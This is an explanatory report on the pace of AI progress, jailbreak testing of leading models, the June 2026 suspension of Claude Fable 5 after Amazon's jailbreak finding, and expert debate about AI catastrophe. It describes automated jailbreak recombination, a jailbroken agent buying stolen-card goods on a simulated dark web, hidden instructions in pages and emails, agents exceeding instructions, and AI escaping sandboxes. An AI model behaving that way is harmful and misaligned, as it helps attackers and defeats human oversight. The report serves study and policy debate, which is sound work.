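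Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. Its author thinks AI progress would double if researchers did all their work about five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's estimate implies they would have to work about 40 times as fast. A true fourfold gain would therefore bring Anthropic close to doubling its rate of progress, and the author would expect powerful AI much sooner. But staff may overestimate how much time a tool saves them, and the work AI speeds up most isn't always the work that holds up progress.

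AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. AI doing AI research is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic didn't release its coding agent until February 2025. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

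### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to calculate whether AI's contribution is large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

They ask how much a one-point gain on Epoch's index must raise research productivity to lead to another point. On past data, one more point takes roughly 15% better algorithms. Algorithms have become roughly three times better each year while research effort has also roughly tripled, so 15% better algorithms take about 15% more effort. One point therefore leads to the next only if it makes research at least 15% more productive.

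Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over the same period, it rose about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. That 9% is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold improvement a year. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, and a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But technical workers in a METR survey reported a 1.4- to twofold gain in productivity. Even a twofold gain is only about 4% per point, which is too little under either estimate.

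The 9% is also an average over more than a year. The most recent points have probably added more than the earlier ones, because a model that can run experiments by itself is much more useful to a researcher than one that suggests the next line of code. Chan and colleagues agree that AI had not reached the threshold by September 2026, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Which doubts have weakened

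The doubt about whether AI can carry out research has weakened most. Several interviewees had treated long, independent work as a milestone, and one company scientist wanted to see models complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. At the time, participants put them at one or two hours. By 2026 METR estimated that Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours, as Anthropic reports, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. (This is the length of task a model completes half the time, so it says little about reliability.)

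The doubt that AI can have groundbreaking ideas has weakened less. Models now sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will work, and an automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop. But workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than inventing a new approach to AI. The PhD student who expressed the doubt about groundbreaking ideas already expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within a year or two, so successes of that kind don't refute the student's argument.

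A lack of data limits AI more in some subjects than in others. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work, so they depend less on human examples. AI research is partly like this, because a system can often test whether a change made a model better. Biology is less suitable, since many experiments are slow and expensive. Being able to test changes to models weakens the objection that a lack of data would stop AI from improving AI, but a lack of data is still a good reason to doubt that AI would improve equally fast at everything else.

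The argument about computing power is still strong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other work. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms wouldn't remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full training runs by the same proportion. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, which would help a great deal if it worked more generally, but nobody outside the AI companies has the data to tell whether it does.

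Training time is also still a limit. A leading model can take three months or more to train, and a company can't learn everything about the model until training ends. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but there is no direct evidence on how far this can go.

The estimates of *r* mostly support the optimists on diminishing returns, but they are too uncertain to settle the question. They also describe what happens after AI has taken over all the research. If people still have to do some essential part of it, a larger AI workforce will mostly wait for them, and the first column of the table won't apply.

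### Powerful AI without a runaway

A person who accepts all these doubts can still expect very powerful AI. When *r* is exactly 1, progress never speeds up, but software still doubles in efficiency nine times, becoming 512 times as efficient, in under three and a half years. Even in the column where progress fades, this takes less than eight years. Those columns assume a fixed number of chips, but companies keep buying more.

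The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics held this position, since they thought very capable AI was likely by 2100. In Field's terms, someone who doubts an explosion can also hold either the tool view or the agent view, because how fast AI improves doesn't determine whether it will have drives of its own.

Conversely, an explosion might not produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. AI could become far better than any human at these while remaining mediocre at work where success is harder to define. Chan and colleagues list cyberattacks among the areas where AI might become superhuman early. Jailbreaking such a system could be very dangerous even if the system had no aims of its own and was poor at most other things.

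Ord argues that the most extreme kind of explosion is harder to achieve than recent models imply, but he still thinks self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous. He points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress. If that had begun in October 2026, governments would have until October 2027 to prepare for the AI models they would otherwise have faced in 2036.

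## What tests of safeguards show, and why experts read them differently

Anyone with an account can test a safeguard by sending a request the model should refuse and checking the response, and a colleague can repeat the test. A researcher who distrusts every forecast about AI can therefore still be sure that jailbreaks happen. No experiment can yet show whether AI will improve itself faster than people can keep up. Experts disagree about how much jailbreaks matter, because a safeguard can fail without anyone coming to harm.

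### The same attacks on four models

In a recent broad comparison, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested whether jailbreaks could get four leading models to help with chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) describes how the group broke known jailbreaks into parts and recombined them automatically. FAR.AI tried roughly 1,500 combinations, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI.

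A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | hundreds | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | hundreds | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | none | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none | over $14,000 |

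The cost is an estimate of what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend before finding a working jailbreak. If each try cost $10 and one combination in five worked, the attacker would spend $50 on average. The estimate is much less certain for a model on which no tested combination worked. If one combination in 1,500 worked, a test of 1,500 combinations picked at random would still fail to find one that worked about 37% of the time.

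FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that passing its test doesn't guarantee security. The group withheld some attacks, and its main figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert attacker could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI concludes that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology", because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that already has a defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Both can be right, since a company can keep making jailbreaks harder without ever making them impossible. Experts who look at how much effort a jailbreak takes will therefore see progress that experts who ask only whether safeguards can fail will not.

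### Whether safeguards are getting harder to defeat

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures the effort of jailbreaking in experts' time instead of money. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

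The 40-fold figure compares only two models, so it doesn't show how fast the whole industry is improving. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, AISI's Xander Davies said that the latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. He thinks safeguards improve mainly through effort and investment, not because models become more capable. If so, a company that doesn't invest in safeguards could release a more capable model that is just as easy to jailbreak as its last one.

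In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, the number of hours experts need to find one becomes a less useful measure of security. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after February, so this result doesn't show whether they would resist the attack.

### What a count leaves out

A success rate is the share of attempts in which a model gives an answer it should have withheld, and it depends a lot on how the tester makes those attempts. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compares attacks that use one message with attacks that continue over a conversation. The two success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for a model called Nova Lite. A company could choose whichever test made its model look safer. (Cisco sells protection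 for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its point about methods doesn't depend on that.)

FAR.AI's counts also depend on its threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of the harmful requests in a subject wouldn't count, though it might be good enough for a criminal with one request in mind. The hundreds of universal jailbreaks represent fewer separate faults, because many of them share parts, and one repair could stop a lot of them at once.

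A count of jailbreaks also doesn't measure how useful the model remains with its safeguards in place, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Most importantly, a count of jailbreaks doesn't measure harm. For a jailbreak to cause harm, someone has to want to do harm, the model's answer has to be correct, it has to add something the person couldn't easily get elsewhere, and the person has to carry out the plan.

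Ranking models by how often attackers get past their safeguards can put them in the wrong order of danger. In an invented example, attackers get past one model's safeguards in 90% of attempts, but its answers contain nothing they couldn't find in a library. They get past a second model's safeguards in only 1% of attempts, but each success raises their chance of completing an attack by ten percentage points. A thousand attempts on the first model lead to no extra attacks, while a thousand on the second lead to about one (1,000 × 1% × 10%).

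### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 experts and officials disagreed publicly about the difference between a failed safeguard and a harm. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a few trusted organisations. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including filters, called classifiers, that block requests related to hacking.

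Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies contacted officials too.

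The two sides give different accounts of the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

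Talks in Washington deadlocked within days. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) still had to approve Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What each side said about the jailbreak

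Officials argued that the finding gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the government didn't treat other companies' models the same way because none of them surpassed the level Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the dispute.

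Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws the model found as minor, relatively simple and already known. The company later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic also warned that withdrawing models over findings like this would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

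Katie Moussouris went further and said there had been no bypass. She founded the company Luta Security, helped create the Pentagon's first programme to reward people who report flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert who read the research. The researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it, and the researchers then took several manual steps to make scripts that test the repairs. Defenders do this every day, so in her view the model behaved as it should. Anthropic had sent her the report, but she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

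Under the usual definition, Amazon probably did find a jailbreak, because Fable 5 did something that its classifiers were set to block. Anthropic more or less accepts this. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says Amazon's finding involved only requests within that margin. Moussouris is more persuasive on how serious the finding was, because her description fits Anthropic's tests on weaker models. However, the same answer in cybersecurity often helps both defenders and attackers. A script that triggers a flaw to test a repair can also show an attacker how to exploit computers whose owners haven't installed the repair.

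Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Most of them hadn't read the report, so the letter is weak evidence about the jailbreak. It says that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", whereas Anthropic says Mythos 5 does this more effectively than any other model. Anthropic also wanted the controls lifted, but its reasons were partly incompatible with the signatories'. A great deal depended on Fable 5's safeguards holding if Anthropic is right about Mythos 5, but much less if other models are similarly capable.

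The government could reply that a harmless result is still a warning, because a safeguard that fails on a minor request within two days might later fail on a serious one. The public evidence for this is limited and mostly second-hand. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the NSA examined the findings and concluded that attackers could remove the safeguards. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which supports the centre's assessment, but Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards by then.

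Politics may also have mattered. The administration and Anthropic had already fallen out over military uses of Anthropic's models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive for the controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. He didn't say whether the original finding had been dangerous.

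### What the repair cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find the same flaws. For this technique, the fix may have done little except change which model finds the flaws.

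Moussouris had predicted that any fix would mainly slow down defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says this happened, and that attackers can use foreign or downloadable models instead. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to hinder defenders. Nobody has published a count of the attacks the new classifier prevents or the repairs it delays, so it's hard to say whether the fix was worthwhile.

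### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

The dispute went on so long partly because the AI industry had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity. On 30 June Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The table rates the Amazon finding and FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 on these criteria. The ratings are rough and come from neither Anthropic nor FAR.AI.

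| Criterion | Amazon's finding on Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How far it takes the user beyond existing tools | barely, since weaker models gave the same results | unclear |
| How many harmful tasks it works for | few, as far as is public | most of those tested |
| How easily someone can turn it into an attack | not easily, since it took several steps by hand | unclear, since the test counted answers, not attacks |
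| How easily someone can find it | easily, once the press had described it | easily in some cases, with parts that take about 15 minutes to find online |

The government suspended Fable 5 over the finding in the middle column, which looks much less serious than the one on the right.

A weakness of the first criterion is that it compares a jailbroken model with whatever else is available, so a jailbreak scores lower as rival models improve, even if all of them are becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's tests on weaker models are a good argument that Fable 5 added little risk, but they won't reassure someone who, like Jassy, worries about the hacking abilities of every leading model.

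### Why better models raise the stakes

In the earlier example, the second invented model led to one extra attack per thousand attempts. If its successor raised an attacker's chance of completing an attack by 30 points instead of ten, the same safeguards would allow three extra attacks per thousand attempts. The developer would have to cut successful jailbreaks to a third to keep the risk the same.

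Models are improving in areas where safeguards matter. AISI's December 2025 report found them up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In late 2024, AISI also saw the first models that could write accurate protocols for experiments, and laboratory work has since shown that such protocols are feasible. Because safeguards and abilities are both getting stronger, the fact that a jailbreak now takes hours instead of minutes doesn't alone show whether misuse has become more or less likely.

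The stakes rise again when a model can act through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can then do much of the work that a model that only answers questions would leave to the user, who may lack the skill or patience to finish it. *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an assistant in a simulated setting that refused a task involving stolen credit card data. Once jailbroken, it searched an imitation of the dark web, found forums and made purchases. A real criminal market would be harder to navigate than a simulation. Testing such a model requires checking what it does over many steps, which takes far more work than checking a single answer.

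An attacker can hide instructions in the web pages and emails that a model with tools reads, so the person using the model may be the victim. Some agents have also exceeded their instructions without being jailbroken, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What testers conclude from breaking models

Gleave, who breaks AI models for a living, has worked for a decade on how AI systems hold up under attack. Until recently, he doubted that anyone could build good defences against people trying to cause as much harm as possible. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he is now fairly optimistic that careful developers can contain the worst misuse, even though new jailbreaks appear every year. His reasons include new ways to monitor a model's written reasoning and internal states, and the strength of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

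He isn't optimistic about every company. FAR.AI expects attackers to try another model when one refuses, so overall security depends largely on the least protected leading model they can reach. This applies to tasks that all the leading models can do, but an attacker who needs an ability that only the best-protected model has gains nothing by switching.

The interview also describes members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, using chatbots to troubleshoot explosives and training one another to jailbreak the chatbots. If the account is accurate, it is better evidence of danger than a count from laboratory tests, because the people involved intend harm. It doesn't show that the chatbots made their bombs work better.

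Testers also worry about what happens after they find a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Some jailbreaks that researchers have found may therefore remain in place even though companies could fix them.

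Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards completely. Davies has seen much less progress on safeguarding these models than on those that companies keep on their own computers. When Amazon reported its finding, Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and add a new classifier, but a developer can't do either to copies that people have already downloaded.

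## Experts who hold the mixed view, and those who reject it

Few experts have publicly stated both halves of the mixed view. LeCun comes close. He thinks language models are hard to control and won't lead to human-level intelligence, and he gives much the same reason for both, but weak safeguards don't alarm him much.

### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

In talks he gave in 2023, LeCun said that models which write one small piece of text, or token, after another are "doomed" and "not controllable". Suppose each token has a small probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back on course. The chance that an answer *n* tokens long is still acceptable at the end is:

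P = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 0.1%, a 100-token answer is acceptable about 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer less than 0.01% of the time.

LeCun takes this as a reason to distrust safeguards, because more training can make *e* smaller but can't make it zero. It is also a reason to doubt that language models can do long, difficult work, which takes many correct steps in a row.

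The formula's weak point is its assumption that a model never recovers from a mistake. Some of the research tasks that models now attempt take about 500,000 tokens. To succeed at half of them without ever correcting itself, a model would need an *e* of about one in 700,000. Models probably make mistakes and then fix them instead. Their success at long tasks is therefore good evidence against the formula as a limit on what they can do. It is much less reassuring about safeguards, because a model that still fails half the time is vulnerable to an attacker who can keep trying.

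LeCun also argues that people and animals learn how the physical world works mostly by watching it and acting in it, and that a model trained on text can't learn this way. In May 2024 he wrote that someone needs at least a hint of a design for a system "smarter than a house cat" before anyone urgently works out how to control AI much smarter than people. That October he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S."

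His alternative, which he set out in the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is a machine that plans. It uses an internal model of the world to predict where several possible series of actions would lead, scores the predicted results against its objectives, and carries out the series with the best score. Developers would build in some objectives as guardrails that the machine can't unlearn. A kitchen robot, for example, might have a guardrail against swinging a knife near a person. If someone told it to chop faster, it would reject any plan that broke this rule, however clever the wording of the request.

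If this design worked, it would deal with jailbreaks better than training a model to refuse, because every decision would include the check. But someone still has to write the guardrails, and a rule against harming people's interests is harder to state than a rule about knives. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio compares the problem to the law, where societies have tried for centuries to write down what they want and corporations still find loopholes.

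LeCun expects engineers to improve guardrails gradually, as they did with aircraft. In the same exchange about the house cat, he compared worrying today to urgently trying to make jet airliners safe in 1925. Bengio responds to almost the same comparison in an FAQ he wrote after GPT-4 came out. He writes that he "used to think exactly like this", but that a technology with over 100 million users is well past the stage of the Wright brothers. He adds that governments adapt slowly, and that monitoring, licensing and audits don't depend on knowing a machine's final design.

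### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defending elsewhere

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Their 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, argues that developers can't make a model safe from misuse by working on the model alone.

Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends fake emails to steal passwords. The criminal might ask a model for a polite message telling customers to update their accounts, and a bank's marketing department might ask for the same message. The fraud is in the link that the criminal adds afterwards, which the model never receives. The model therefore can't refuse the criminal without also refusing the bank. The dispute over Fable 5 involved the same difficulty, because code that tests a repair can also help an attacker.

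Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the defence downstream, at the places an attack has to pass through. Email services can scan for malicious links, and browsers can warn people before they open one. These defences also work against criminals who write their own emails or use a downloaded model with its safeguards removed.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that superintelligence probably won't arrive suddenly. It predicts that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, courts and power companies have even more reason to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm.

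Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system with few permissions can't do much, so people who don't fully trust its aims can still limit its access, monitor it and install fail-safes. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

These experts hold a less alarmed version of the mixed view. They have little faith in the safeguards inside models, but they aren't especially worried when those safeguards fail, because they never wanted safety to depend on them.

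In late 2025 they published a list of points on which they agreed with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both sides accepted that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether it will come soon.

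Downstream defences suit some threats better than others. An email filter can stop a million fake messages a day at almost no cost. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, but if a dangerous virus gets through and spreads, no filter can stop it. The argument about slow adoption also has a gap, because it covers only organisations that choose to use AI. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone there choosing to let them in.

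### Bengio's four probabilities

Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, writes that he would really like someone to convince him there is no need to worry. Instead of asking for a single P(doom), his FAQ asks experts how likely they think four statements are:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if A is true, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
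- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly:

P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D))

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each kind of doubt lowers the result.

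| Assumption | A | B | C | D | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 7.5% |
| Nobody ever makes an AI with dangerous aims of its own | 50% | 50% | 0% | 80% | 5% |
| Superhuman AI is unlikely within ten years | 5% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 0.75% |
| Defences almost always work | 50% | 50% | 50% | 99% | about 0.4% |

Ruling out rogue machines removes only a third of the risk here, because people can still use the AI to do harm. So the tool view alone gives someone who expects superhuman AI soon little reason to be calm. Doubts about timing, like LeCun's, or confidence in defences, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, make a far larger difference.

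Bengio disputes both. In the FAQ he gave a 95% chance that superhuman AI would arrive between five and twenty years later. That estimate is now a few years old, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact date, since people prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come. He agreed with sceptics that AI still lacked fundamental pieces, but said companies were spending billions to find them. He also argued that an AI could be dangerous without beating people at everything, just as a virus can be dangerous without any intelligence.

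Bengio notes that societies developed their defences against human attackers, and nobody knows how well those defences would hold against something more intelligent. AI systems could help with defence, but developers would first have to make them safe. He worries most that a new algorithm could suddenly put one AI far ahead of all the others, including those that would have to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a jump is unlikely, and this is probably where they and Bengio differ most.

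Bengio also rejects the idea that concern about future AI distracts from present harms. He treats catastrophes as one end of a range of harms that includes discrimination and the concentration of wealth, and he wants the same regulation to cover them all.

### Experts with only half the view on record

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade is a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In September 2026 he said that arguments for human extinction "just don't really hold water" (Los Angeles Times, *How AI could put humanity at risk*, 2026). He called them "sci-fi" and said they appeal to a "childish style of thinking" and help AI companies recruit certain kinds of people.

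Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*, which carries the same story, quotes him only on extinction. It shows his scepticism about that threat, but not whether he worries about jailbreaks and AI-assisted hacking, as one might assume from his job. He also doesn't say at which step the arguments fail, which makes his comment hard to weigh against Bengio's.

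The story itself gives a stronger case that people are the main danger. It describes a report by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because the command systems have strict safeguards. They warned that this could change if AI became part of the decision to launch. In their scenario for an engineered pandemic, people direct the attack, not an autonomous AI. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think safety comes from the systems around the AI, and lasts only as long as those systems keep the AI out.

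Rishub Jain, who worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded the AI safety company Sampura Research in 2026, has spoken publicly about the other half. The BBC interviewed him for an article about AI company staff who doubt the extinction warnings, some of whom had answered its questions with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". Mesazhi, an Albanian news site, retells the article.

Jain said the mockery came partly from familiarity. The idea that AI would kill everyone wasn't new to staff, he said, because people had discussed it for many years. In the retelling, this remark appears among the sceptics' comments and sounds dismissive, but someone who has taken the danger seriously for a decade could say the same thing. Jain also said that experts hold more nuanced opinions than the public debate suggests, and that there are many concrete risks to prevent, including users or hackers getting around a model's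 safety restrictions.

Jain counts jailbreaks as a real danger. Mesazhi attributes no view to him on how likely extinction is, so it would be wrong to list him as someone who dismisses it.

Yes-or-no questions lose even more detail. In October 2025, The Conversation, a site for articles by academics, asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell and colleagues). An expert who answers no may be very worried about present systems or not worried at all. Five people are also too few to show what the field thinks.

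### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

The BBC was asking because of Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that his post on X had over 150 million views. According to Dnes.bg's Bulgarian article *Работещите в сферата на ИИ са "искрено уплашени" за бъдещето на човечеството*, he then told the BBC there is a high chance everyone will die in the near future unless progress slows. He said colleagues feared the danger could appear within two years, and that some were thinking of buying land because they expected instability.

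Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him with the estimate of more than 10% within a decade. His reason, quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*, is that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He believes the company is making a sincere effort, but added that it isn't clearly on track to find a plan. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

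This is a serious admission from someone whose job is to find the plan. But lacking a plan for superintelligence is dangerous only if superintelligence arrives before there is one, so LeCun could agree with the admission and still not be worried.

Christiano has become more alarmed as well. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term", and is joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce it. Semafor makes the change sound larger than it was, since in 2023 he already put the chance of a deadly AI takeover at 10–20%. His view of how soon it could happen has changed more.

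Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave the most direct argument against the mixed view. According to CBS News, he wrote on the day Coxon resigned that companies "can't even align or control their AIs today" and that future systems will be smarter and harder to understand. He treats the failures of present safeguards as a warning of much worse ones, while someone with the mixed view accepts that present safeguards fail but doesn't conclude that much worse failures will follow.

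The sceptical staff who spoke to the BBC wanted more evidence. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought Coxon's fears were exaggerated because he gave so little detail. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. That is true, but Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance doesn't require it to be inevitable.

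Coxon concedes the point about detail, writing that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needs to get better at it. Worried researchers often reply with a comparison to chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. The comparison is only partly fair, because the beginner's confidence rests on thousands of earlier games and there have been no AI takeovers to learn from.

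Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can test the claim. She says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that science needs claims people can prove or disprove, to keep it from becoming like a religious argument. Some of the warnings can be tested. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within months and cause billions of dollars in damage. Coxon told the BBC that this could happen within six months to a year. If no AI can do anything like it by September 2027, their judgement will look worse, though an extinction forecast for the 2030s would still be untested.

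The most detailed exchange in the Scripps article is about engineered viruses. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a superintelligent AI tricking someone into making and releasing one, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Soares suggests that it might use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the attempt would more likely fail. He compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where the order, temperature and surroundings all matter and one misplaced piece ruins the model. He says that if making a virus were simple, designing drugs would be easy too.

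Xing is describing how hard biology is for today's people and tools, while Larsen and Soares assume something much smarter, so they are partly discussing different things. Xing's objection still has some force against a superintelligence, because biological experiments take time, and other people could notice while even a clever designer waits for results. The objection is weaker against a pandemic that kills many people but not everyone, because far less would have to go right.

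### A sceptic who changed his mind

David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's public safety documents, joined the company in 2023 skeptical of both the hype and the predictions of doom. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* reports that after three years there, he could no longer be sure that the arguments for catastrophic risk were wrong. He resigned in autumn 2026.

In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson says he fears near-term attacks on power, water and nuclear command systems, whether people or AI carry them out. He worries most about loss of control, which he says is still "a little ways out". He connects the two risks through AI's ability to break out of sandboxes. Developers are training AI in many skills, including this one, and it may one day be better at getting out than they are at keeping it in. After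 that, safety would depend on the AI wanting to do the right thing when nobody is watching.

His remedy resembles what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. He wants the layers of protection that airlines and nuclear plants have, so that one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster. People who disagree about superintelligence can apparently agree on a good deal of practical policy.

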